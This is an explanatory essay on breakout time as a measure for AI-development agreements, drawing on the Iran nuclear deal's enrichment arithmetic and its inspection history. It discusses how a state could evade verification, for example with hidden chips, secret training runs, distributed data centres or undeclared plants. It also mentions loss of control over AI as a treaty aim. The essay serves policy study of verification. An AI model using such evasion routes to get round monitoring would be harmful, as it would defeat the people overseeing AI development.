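# Breakout time as a measure for comparing ways to verify AI agreements

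## What breakout time measures and what an AI agreement would check

Breakout time is how long a state that breaks an agreement would need to get from what the agreement permits to a specified dangerous capability. The measure comes from nuclear arms control and became prominent with the 2015 Iran deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb. In 2026, writers on AI policy began applying it to agreements, all still hypothetical, under which the United States, China and perhaps other states would limit AI development and check each other's compliance.

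Checking an AI agreement would take a lot of work. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. States might want to attest to many things, including the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer carried out, evaluation results, the uses of a finished model, and the size and speed of the computers behind it. Few of the tools for this are ready. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) wrote in an August 2026 report on automated AI research that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on verification technology.

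Access also reveals secrets. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a US-China agreement limiting the size of training runs. To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and workload details. The same data could show how quickly the monitored state can mobilise its computers and which of its sites do national-security work. A government that accepts such checks at one stage of the process may well refuse them at the next.

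A negotiator has to choose which stages of AI development to check, and the options are hard to compare. Inspecting chip factories gives a count of chips, while satellite surveillance gives some chance of spotting a secret data centre. Breakout time lets a negotiator compare such checks in months, because a useful check either lengthens the time a violator needs or shortens the time others need to catch and stop the violator.

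### The clock and the margin

Breakout time is how long a violator would take to get from the models, chips and knowledge it has at the start to a given dangerous capability. An analyst has to choose and state both the starting point and the endpoint, because an earlier start or a more distant endpoint gives a longer time for the same violator.

*AI breakout time*, an essay published on the online forum LessWrong in September 2026, uses the measure to decide how strict a pause in AI development should be. It argues that the limit should be low enough that a violation could be caught before the violator reaches a dangerous capability. The essay considers a limit just below the dangerous level too high, because today's models already help researchers build the next ones, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability will go faster than the fifth before it. A model 80% of the way there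 might do no harm itself and still leave a violator too close to the endpoint for anyone to catch the violation in time.

How long is long enough depends on the other parties. Detection time is the time from the start of a violation to a finding that other parties accept. Response time is the time they then need to stop the violation or offset it. What remains is the margin:

margin = breakout time − detection time − response time

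Other parties can respond to a violation in time only if the margin is positive, meaning that detection and response together take less time than breakout. Daley writes that an AI regime that detects a forbidden training run only after the violator has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Closing the data centre that produced the model does little good once copies exist in several places.

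The words "that other parties accept" matter in the definition of detection time, because a suspicious satellite picture does not end that time if the accused state has an innocent explanation and others believe it. Daley recounts a similar problem in the nuclear test ban negotiations of early 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven on-site inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not results from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

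In a hypothetical case, two states, North and South, agree to train no model more capable than those they already have. They fear a model that can do AI research without human help, so breakout time is measured to that endpoint. South starts a secret project. Its engineers need two months to install their chips, seven to train a model and three to refine it, so breakout time is twelve months. North's intelligence services take eight months to notice the project, investigate it and convince the other parties. Sanctions then take five months to work. The margin is 12 − 8 − 5, or minus one month, so South finishes a month before the sanctions take effect.

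North has money for one improvement. Wider surveillance of power grids would cut detection time from eight months to six, for a margin of plus one month. Tighter security around existing models would force South to start from an older one, adding three months to breakout time, for a margin of plus two months. Tighter security is the better buy, even though it wouldn't shorten detection time.

Both results depend on the estimate that South needs twelve months. If it really needs nine, neither improvement is enough alone, and North needs both to get a margin of one month. Errors of that size are easy to make in estimates about AI. *AI breakout time* asks for a planned breakout time of two to three years largely because its author wants to be confident that the true figure is at least one year.

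### Compute, training and weights

An AI model of the kind at issue here is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the program that runs them. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model does well on its training material. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the capacity to do that arithmetic is usually called compute.

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The capacity of a stock of chips is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A chip twice as fast counts as two. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, though real runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40% would complete about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.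 The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how long a secret run would take, given an estimate of hidden compute, meaning AI chips that a party holds outside the agreement's monitoring.

Compute attracts negotiators because it is physical. A large training run needs chips, electricity and coordination, and as Daley notes, it can leave evidence before the model is finished. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that lower the compute needed for a given capability, steadily weakens the connection. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an agreement that caps training compute and points out that AI would still improve under it, even with the cap set below what developers commonly use, because methods and training data would keep getting better. Breakout time therefore shrinks each year, since the same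 hidden chips reach the same endpoint sooner.

Weights raise a different problem because they are expensive to produce, but anyone with access can copy the file. The leading American companies keep their weights private and let customers use the models over the internet. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and such a release is practically impossible to undo. Even if an agreement ordered the destruction of every private model above some level, a violator would still start from the best open-weight model. IFP puts that model around eight months behind the frontier, and *AI breakout time* puts it six to eight months behind.

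### What an inspector could observe at each stage

For the purposes of an agreement, a stage of AI development is a step that inspectors can check separately. The seven stages are chip production, chip stocks, data centres, training runs, research, model weights and use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is the fullest survey of how to check them, and it assumes that the party trying to cheat is a well-funded state.

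Chip production is the tightest bottleneck, because the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to *AI breakout time*, ASML makes about 60 of these machines a year, and each costs $200 million to $400 million. Inspectors could track the machines and count the chips leaving the factories that use them.

Chip stocks are the chips that someone already has. Inspectors could visit declared sites, count the chips there and install cameras to check that none are removed. Future chips might also report their own location, which a verifier would confirm by timing their replies to servers around the world. That works only if nobody can extract the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself.

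Data centres are large buildings that need a lot of power and cooling, so satellite images and infrared sensors can help find them. Meters inside a declared data centre can record its power draw. IFP considers undeclared sites a job for intelligence agencies. Scher and Thiergart expect chip tracking to be more reliable than searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites, some of which may be quite small.

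For training runs, a verifier could examine a data centre's register of what its chips have been doing and re-run a sample of the declared jobs on a computer that both sides trust. The verifier would then assess whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

Research, the work of finding better methods, leaves much less visible evidence. Inspectors could interview staff, hear from whistleblowers, and ask how a company divides its compute between experiments and paying customers. IFP wants American developers to publish figures that include this division and the amount of research they hand over to AI.

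An inspector checking model weights mostly observes how the file is protected, for example whether the data centre holding it restricts outgoing traffic tightly enough to keep a copy from leaving. Secure hardware could also show that the model being evaluated is the one the developer runs.

Use means running a finished model, which engineers call inference. Inspectors could monitor the jobs on known chips, or limit the connections between groups of chips so that they can carry text but not the much heavier traffic of a training run. Inspectors would have to know about every copy of the model, which would be difficult. Use also matters more than it once did because, as Daley observes, reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computation while they run, without a new training run that inspectors could detect.

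Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of this states could put in place soon. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, and that some agreements need only existing hardware. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful too, but they say the vast majority of the methods they review need years of research first. In the meantime, they would rely on people inspecting data centres in person, which states find hard to accept.

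### What the agreement is for

Which stages are worth spending money on depends on the treaty aim, meaning what the agreement is meant to prevent. One aim is to prevent misuse by small groups, such as a few people using a model to help them create a deadly virus. Another is to prevent loss of control over AI, where systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop them. The third is to prevent a destabilising race between states, in which each fears that the other will gain a permanent lead. Each aim implies its own endpoint and often a different violator, so breakout time has to be measured separately for each.

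Proposed agreements vary accordingly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) mainly addresses loss of control. The agreement would delay AI far more capable than humans. Its acknowledged drawbacks include forgoing useful AI capabilities, giving up the American lead, costs to industry and a risk that inspections leak sensitive information. Daley's example is much less restrictive and fits the worry about a race. The two states would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, and both could keep developing AI.

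### Where US-China talks stand

No agreement limiting AI development is in force as of early December 2026. The United States and China have a dialogue and a plan for warning each other of accidents.

During Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and added a channel for reporting incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. It also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insisting that the dialogue must not "drift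 toward global governance".

Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to *Trump: Kunstig intelligens blev drøftet med Xi* (2026), in the Danish newspaper B.T., Trump said afterwards that they both saw at least minimal guardrails as a good thing. When asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions.

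Treasury Secretary Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the two leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement would restrict how armed forces use AI, but both countries could still build more capable models. That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

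In August, IFP recommended that the US government use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

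## How breakout time was calculated and used for Iran

Negotiators built the 2015 Iran deal around breakout time, which is simple enough to calculate by hand. It was the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, starting with the uranium and enrichment machines it already had.

### From natural uranium to one bomb

A uranium bomb uses uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% of it, while weapons-grade uranium contains about 90%. Iran raises the share with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that split uranium gas into one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer. Engineers connect the centrifuges in groups called cascades, which often contain about 170 machines.

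The separative work unit (SWU) is the standard measure of the effort needed to enrich uranium. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (Heinonen, 2015) estimates that one bomb requires about 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium, and that making this much from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. Heinonen used to run inspections at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog.

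The figure of 5,000 comes from some bookkeeping. All the uranium that goes in, called the feed, comes out either as product or as waste, called tails. The same is true of the uranium-235 in it. If x is the share of uranium-235 in each:

feed = product + tails

feed × x(feed) = product × x(product) + tails × x(tails)

Suppose that the tails still contain 0.3% uranium-235. Each kilogram of product at 90% then takes about 218 kg of natural uranium. A standard formula gives the work:

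SWU = product × V(product) + tails × V(tails) − feed × V(feed), where V = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

This comes to about 193 SWU per kilogram, or 5,200 SWU for 27 kg. A state with plenty of natural uranium could leave 0.4% in the tails instead and need only about 4,600 SWU, so 5,000 is a fair round number.

The next step is to divide by what the machines can do. In early 2015, Iran had about 9,000 of its first-generation centrifuges, the IR-1, in operation. Each did between 0.75 and 1 SWU of work a year. At the higher rate:

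breakout time = 5,000 SWU ÷ (9,000 machines × 1 SWU per year) = 0.56 years

This gives a breakout time of six to seven months. Iran also had almost 9,000 idle IR-1 centrifuges, and switching them on would have cut the time to about three months.

### Why a stock of low-enriched uranium saves so much time

Iran did not have to start from natural uranium, because it also had 7.5 to 8 tonnes of uranium gas enriched to 3.5%. Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% is already done when it reaches 3.5%. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, reaching 3.5% means removing 800 of the other atoms, which leaves 7 in 200. Going from 3.5% to 90% means removing only about 192 more.

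Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off* estimates that enriching natural uranium to about 4% takes 60–70% of the work needed for a bomb. Reaching 20% takes about 90% of the work, according to *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supported the 2015 deal. The formula above puts the share of work at about 98% for uranium enriched to 60%, a level that became important later.

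A violator with a large stock of low-enriched uranium can go even faster by leaving more of the uranium-235 unextracted. *Coming Up Short*, a 2026 blog post that works through Iranian breakout scenarios, assumes that Iran discards tails still containing 1.5% uranium-235. Making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium then uses about 1,000 kg of low-enriched uranium but only about 1,000 SWU, a fifth of the work needed when starting from natural uranium.

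Heinonen made the estimates below shortly before the deal. The last row uses the number of machines that the press then expected the deal to allow, with the stock cut to 500 kg.

| IR-1 machines running | From natural uranium | Using low-enriched stock |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 6–7 months | 3 months |
| 18,000 | about 3 months | 4–6 weeks |
| 6,500 | about 9 months | 7–8 months (500 kg only) |

### How a one-year target became limits on machines and stock

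Before the deal, Iran's breakout time was two to three months. The Obama administration wanted at least a year, partly for political reasons. Gary Samore, a former White House arms control coordinator, said a year was "what they need to have in order to sell the deal" to Congress and allies. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, quoted him in a critical essay published in February 2015.

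There was also a practical argument for a long breakout time. Heinonen argues that it has to cover both detection time and response time, which he calls action time. If Iran did not try to hide its work, inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act. If it did, inspectors would depend on analysing dust and swabs from its plants. A first set of samples would take at least two months, and a confirming set would take another month. Heinonen feared that other states would then have only three or four months to act.

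In July 2015, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*, Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges installed, with about 10,200 of them enriching uranium. The deal it reached that month with six powers let it keep 6,104 IR-1 centrifuges installed and enrich uranium with 5,060 of them for ten years. For 15 years, Iran could enrich only to 3.67%, a typical level for power-station fuel, and hold no more than 300 kg of the product. The surplus centrifuges and their pipework went into storage under IAEA seal so that Iran could not easily reconnect them.

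The limit of 5,060 machines closely matches the one-year target, because at 1 SWU per machine per year, they would need almost exactly a year to do 5,000 SWU of work. Iran's permitted stock and any machines it installed after breaking the agreement would shorten that time, but rearranging its cascades for higher enrichment would add to it.

*Coming Up Short* combines these effects in what its author calls a cartoon model. Each kilogram of 3.67% uranium takes about 4.7 SWU, so Iran's permitted machines could produce about 90 kg a month. If Iran added two cascades of IR-1s every month, its stock would grow from 300 kg to the 1,000 kg it needed by the end of the seventh month. Enriching that stock to 90% would take a little under two months. Rearranging the cascades would also take time, bringing the total closer to a year.

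Because negotiators converted every limit into months, they could trade one limit against another. The same model roughly equates 100 kg of low-enriched uranium with a year's work by 470 IR-1 centrifuges, since both represent about 470 SWU. Iran could therefore have kept an extra 100 kg by giving up about 470 centrifuges, and its breakout time would still have been about a year.

In the actual talks, the United States first proposed a limit of 1,500 centrifuges, according to FPRI, but Iran held out for several times as many. American officials then tried to make up the lost breakout time in other ways, mainly by reducing Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Iran would ship the surplus to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel. The final deal applied the same conversion to newer centrifuges. From the eleventh to the thirteenth year, Iran could install advanced machines only if it removed IR-1s with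 the same total output, so adding a machine that did the work of seven IR-1s meant removing seven.

Two sets of limits that give the same breakout time can differ in how easily a violator can evade them. FPRI's essay raises this objection to relying on a low stock limit, because such a limit holds only while Iran keeps handing over what it produces. Iran could pretend to have trouble with a conversion plant or a shipment, and at 90 kg a month its stock would double in less than four months. To evade a limit on centrifuges, Iran would have to install new ones, which is much harder to explain as an accident. A stock limit therefore needs more frequent checks than a centrifuge limit that gives the same breakout time.

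### Significant quantities and the timing of inspections

The 27 kg in the calculation comes from the IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of uranium-235, which is contained in about 27 kg of weapons-grade metal. Some analysts use 25 kg as the total, which makes little difference. For plutonium, the significant quantity is 8 kg. Experienced nuclear states have built bombs with less, but the Arms Control Association expects that a first-time builder would need at least the full amount because some material is wasted in manufacturing.

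The significant quantity, a unit for which AI has no agreed equivalent, also helps determine how often inspectors should visit. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb, and uses the estimate to set a "timeliness goal" for detecting the loss of a significant quantity. The goal is one month for highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, which could become bomb parts within weeks. It is three months for spent reactor fuel, because a state would first have to extract the plutonium, and a year for natural and low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal explains why the agency's guidelines call for a monthly check on Iran's highly enriched uranium, as Reuters (2025) reported.

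The goals depend on the type of material and only a little on how many centrifuges a state has. In early 2015, Iran could have turned its low-enriched uranium into a bomb's worth of weapons-grade material in about three months, much less than the one-year goal. The deal made up for this with much closer monitoring. Inspectors could visit the enrichment sites daily, and instruments measured enrichment levels continuously.

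### Objections to the estimates

Critics of breakout time often object first that it covers only the production of uranium gas. Iran would then have to convert the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble the other components and fit the weapon to a missile. Former American officials estimated that these steps would take about a year. According to the Arms Control Association, a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 was that Iran would need six months to produce the material and about two years to build a bomb. People who mistake breakout time for the time needed to build a bomb think Iran is much closer to having one than it is.

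The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* accepts that there is a good reason to measure only the time Iran would need to produce enough fissile material for a bomb, since this is the hardest and most expensive part of building one. It adds that Iran could hide the later steps more easily. An agreement that waited for signs of bomb-building would rely on detecting the stage that inspectors are least likely to see.

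One bomb's worth of material is also a strange goal for a government. FPRI's essay points out that Iran would need to test a design before anyone believed it worked, and the test would use up its only bomb. Two or three bombs would be a more realistic minimum, and producing the extra material would take longer. By assuming one bomb, the standard estimate errs on the side of caution, which is acceptable in a treaty limit but makes it a poor forecast of what Iran would do.

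A more troubling assumption behind the one-year figure is that Iran would use declared plants, which inspectors already know about. American intelligence agencies thought Iran more likely to use secret ones. Heinonen calls this "sneak-out" the hardest violation to detect, and mentions a mixed version in which Iran makes low-enriched uranium at a known plant and finishes it at a small hidden one. Supporters of the deal replied that its other provisions covered this risk. Inspectors would monitor uranium mines and mills for 25 years and centrifuge production for 20, so a secret programme would need its own supply of everything from ore to centrifuge parts. That is a strong reply, but it depends on the inspections, because the limits on declared machines and stock do little to slow a plant that nobody knows about.

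Even for known plants, estimates vary with the output that analysts assume. Heinonen's table gives seven to eight months for 6,500 centrifuges and 500 kg of stock. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, calculated a year for 6,000 centrifuges and the same stock. The difference of 500 centrifuges explains only a little of the gap between these estimates. Heinonen assumed 1 SWU per centrifuge per year. At 0.75 SWU, the bottom of the range he gives, 6,500 centrifuges starting from natural uranium would need just over 12 months instead of nine.

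The United States could narrow that range for the IR-1 because analysts had more than a decade of IAEA reports on its performance, and the government reportedly ran its own cascade of IR-1s to test its assumptions. Newer machines had no such record. Estimates cited in FPRI's essay put the output of one model, the IR-8, at seven to 16 times that of an IR-1.

Analysts often deal with uncertainty in breakout estimates by assuming the worst case. That makes sense when setting treaty limits, because overestimating breakout time could leave other states too little time to respond. Using worst-case estimates to decide whether to attack is much riskier, because breakout time measures what Iran could do and doesn't show whether its leaders have decided to do it. The Arms Control Association warned in 2020 that a short breakout time could be used to justify a military strike by creating the impression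 that Iran had to be stopped before it produced one significant quantity.

Analysts also disagreed about what the extra months were for. David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security, argued that if breakout were too quick, military action would be the only possible response. FPRI's essay questioned whether diplomacy would work on a government already racing for a bomb, and suggested that the prospect of prompt bombing might deter Iran better than a year of deliberation. A few weeks may be enough if the planned response is air strikes, so a year is worth making concessions for mainly if other states intend to use sanctions and negotiation.

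### From one year to a few days

The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them in steps, telling the IAEA about each step in advance. By June 2020, Iran had 1,088 kg of low-enriched uranium and several hundred advanced centrifuges, and estimates of its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months. The US State Department still judged that Iran was not working on a weapon.

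In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal altogether, which ended the extra inspections, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment. It also began enriching uranium to 60%. Bernard (2023), in *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days*, reported that by September 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security put the breakout time at 12 days. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*, just before the war of June 2025 Iran could have produced enough material for one bomb within days and for up to ten within weeks.

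Breakout time became so short because uranium at 60% needs little further enrichment. Under the formula, turning it into 27 kg at 90% takes only about 60 SWU if the tails are left at 20% enrichment. Starting from natural uranium takes about 80 times as much work. A single cascade of 170 advanced machines, each doing 6 SWU a year, could do the 60 SWU in about three weeks, and Iran had far more than one cascade. Monthly inspections are too slow for this, because a violator could start the day after one and have its material before the next.

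Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined the attacks on June 22. When the attacks began, Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges in its declared enrichment plants and 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said the 60% material could be enough for as many as ten bombs (Associated Press, 2025).

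The bombing destroyed much of Iran's enrichment capacity. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) quotes the Institute for Science and International Security as finding "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the damaged plants. Nobody outside Iran could say what had happened to Iran's stock of enriched uranium.

### Zero enrichment and zero stock

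In 2026, American and Iranian negotiators discussed a much stricter arrangement than the 2015 deal. Under this "zero-zero" proposal, Iran would stop enriching for some period and give up all its enriched uranium. *Coming Up Short* estimates that the proposal would give a breakout time of six to seven months, compared with about a year under the 2015 deal, even though that deal let Iran keep 5,060 centrifuges and 300 kg of enriched uranium.

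The difference comes from how fast Iran can now install centrifuges. In the post's model of the 2015 deal, Iran adds two cascades of IR-1s a month, or about 340 SWU of annual capacity. In 2025, Iran was installing closer to six cascades a month, with each machine doing about 6 SWU a year. This added about 6,000 SWU of annual capacity a month, about 18 times the rate in the model.

Starting with nothing, Iran would spend the first month installing machines. Those machines would do about 500 SWU in the second month. As Iran kept adding cascades, the plant would do about 1,000 SWU in the third month, 1,500 in the fourth and 2,000 in the fifth. The total of 5,000 SWU used to take a year. With the final enrichment and other processing, the whole process would take six or seven months.

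In the model, breakout time would be only four to five months if the 2015 limits were restored unchanged. Reducing Iran's centrifuges to zero would add about two months, which is the most that negotiators could gain by cutting centrifuges.

The author admits that the calculation is crude. It depends heavily on the assumption that Iran can still install centrifuges as fast as it did in 2025. Iran may have kept up that pace by drawing on centrifuges it had already made. If the strikes destroyed those and damaged the workshops, installation would be slower and breakout time longer. Nobody can check, because the IAEA's access to centrifuge production ended in 2021. A new deal could lengthen breakout time somewhat by requiring Iran to destroy spare centrifuges and let inspectors back into the workshops, but the reported terms included neither requirement.

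### Estimating breakout without inspectors

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran at the end of June 2025. By September its monthly check on the highly enriched uranium was overdue, and the agency had lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of how much material exists and where it is. An agreement reached in Cairo that month was supposed to bring inspectors back to the bombed sites, but Iran declared it void in November. By February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into almost all of the undamaged facilities at least once, PBS reported, but not into the damaged ones.

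That same month the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated June 4, states that the agency cannot provide any information on the size, composition or location of the stockpile, or on how many centrifuges Iran has.

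On June 17, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war, but the ceasefire collapsed in July. In late August, Trump said that Washington was not negotiating, while Qatar pressed for more diplomacy, according to *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026).

Published judgments about Iran's programme now differ by years. In June, the Israeli analyst Ben-Yishai wrote in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (2026) that the attacks had delayed the programme by three to five years. In August, experts in Ynet's *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026) thought Iran could build a bomb in less than a year. The two figures measure slightly different things, since a programme can be years behind its old plans and still be able to produce one crude weapon. The starting point is also uncertain enough to support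 very different answers.

Analysts can still calculate Iran's breakout time. If Iran can reach its uranium enriched to 60% and has one working cascade of advanced centrifuges, it needs about three weeks to make enough material for one bomb. If it can't reach the uranium and has to rebuild from nothing, it needs at least six months, and perhaps much longer if its workshops are in ruins. A government can't plan a response around such a wide range, but it can learn from the calculation that the most important unknown is whether Iran can reach the 60% uranium.

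A zero-zero deal would have the same problem. About a tenth of the 440.9 kg is enough for one bomb, so Iran could hand over nearly all of it and still have a breakout time of weeks. Inspectors would have to account for almost every kilogram before anyone could rely on the estimate of six to seven months. They would compare what they found with a figure from June 2025, which the IAEA was still using in its September 2026 report, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The IAEA has also said it will never be able to restore its record of how many centrifuges Iran made after monitoring stopped.

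Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the 2025 attacks began, and inspectors have never seen it. In its latest report, from November 13, the IAEA said it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the United States threatens further attacks. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, and Iran complained about the offer in a letter to the agency, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

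## Choosing the dangerous capability, the starting point and the violator

The Iranian calculation had one violator, a known stock of uranium and centrifuges, and a defined endpoint, which was enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A calculation for AI has no default choice for any of the three. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, applied the idea of breakout time to AI in June 2025, during the bombing of Iran. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he wrote that "we just don't know yet" how long breakout would take. Some specific but important change could take hours, minutes or even seconds, while the most dangerous activities might take months or more.

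Both ends of that range could be right, because they describe different violations. A company with an automated research system might need only seconds to switch off a safety feature that was slowing the system down. A state that has to install hidden chips and train a model needs at least months. An AI breakout time is therefore meaningful only if we know the violator, the starting point and the endpoint.

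The treaty's aim largely determines which dangerous capability, starting point and violator to choose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides the threats from AI into terrorists, uncontrolled AI systems and rival states, which match the three treaty aims. But governments can agree to limit AI without agreeing on why. Finke lists reasons ranging from human extinction to unemployment, and expects signatories to weigh them differently. If the parties never agree on a reason, they have no shared endpoint for calculating breakout time.

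### A pause defined by time

*AI breakout time*, the LessWrong essay from September 2026, makes most of these choices explicitly. It was rushed out before that month's Trump-Xi summit and acknowledges that parts of the proposal are underspecified.

The essay begins with the usual ways to define a pause. Governments could freeze every company at its current level, or let the others catch up with the leader before freezing them all. They could ban models above some dangerous level. They could also cap the chips anyone may hold or the compute used in one training run. The author prefers a limit based on time to all of these. Negotiators would first choose a dangerous capability and a minimum breakout time. They would then permit a model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need at least that long to reach the capability.

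The essay calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years. The endpoint is AI that can improve itself without human help "and/or" AI that can help someone carry out a biological attack, for example with a new virus.

Much of that time is an allowance for error, meant to keep the true figure above a year. If a three-year estimate is three times too long, the true figure is still one year, but the same error in a one-year estimate would leave four months. One reason for choosing a year is that many organisations hold their top-level meetings only that often.

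The author also believes that self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, so a freeze at today's level would miss the target. One remedy is to delete the weights of the strongest existing models. The author's "gut instinct" is to destroy at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Deletion would also hold back other developers, because many of them train their models on the answers of leading models (distillation).

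The other remedy is to tighten the limits on chips, which slows progress from any starting point. The essay suggests that permitting GPT-6 with a cap of N chips might give about the same breakout time as permitting the weaker Fable 5.0 with a cap of 2N. Negotiators made a similar trade between centrifuges and uranium for Iran, but they had the SWU to convert one into the other. The essay's factor of two is only an illustration, and a negotiator who relied on it would badly misjudge the breakout time of one of the two pauses if the true factor were five.

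The limit would also move. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority overseeing the pause could order the best permitted model deleted and fall back to a weaker one. If someone released an open-weight model above the limit, deletion would no longer work, so the authority would reduce the number of chips that anyone could hold. Companies would have to accept that someone else's publication could make their legal model illegal. The essay does not cover how to set up such an authority or attacks on a violator's data centres.

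### Whether the last steps go faster

The case for a low limit relies on the claim that AI progress speeds up as each model helps researchers build the next. The author contrasts this with uranium, since having half the material for a bomb doesn't speed up production of the other half. That is true of the amount of material but less true of enrichment levels, where the last steps are the quickest, as Iran's 60% uranium showed. The more important difference is that researchers can calculate the speed-up for uranium in advance with a formula, but have to measure it for AI.

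The best measurement so far comes from a November 2026 report by METR, an independent research organisation, on how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the report's conclusions. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range about 1.3 to three times), and it saw no strong diminishing returns yet. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone.

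Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, where AI doing AI research is a plausible cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report.

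These findings support the essay's argument and show why it calls for such a large allowance for error. Progress that would have taken three years at the 2024–25 pace takes 18 months at twice that pace, and between 12 and 28 months across METR's range. In the worst case, a three-year estimate based on the old pace would shrink to 12 months and just pass the essay's one-year test, while a two-year estimate would shrink to eight months and fail.

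The acceleration also affects how low the limit has to be. Suppose that getting from some starting model to a dangerous one would take 24 months at a steady pace, and that negotiators want a breakout time of 12 months. They could then permit models up to halfway. Now suppose that help from AI raises the pace evenly, from its original level at the start to double that level at the endpoint. If the best permitted model is a share x of the way there:

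breakout time = 24 × ln(2 / (1 + x)) months

To keep the breakout time at 12 months, x can be no more than 0.21, so the limit has to drop from halfway to about a fifth of the way. With a limit at 80%, a violator would need only 2.5 months instead of 4.8.

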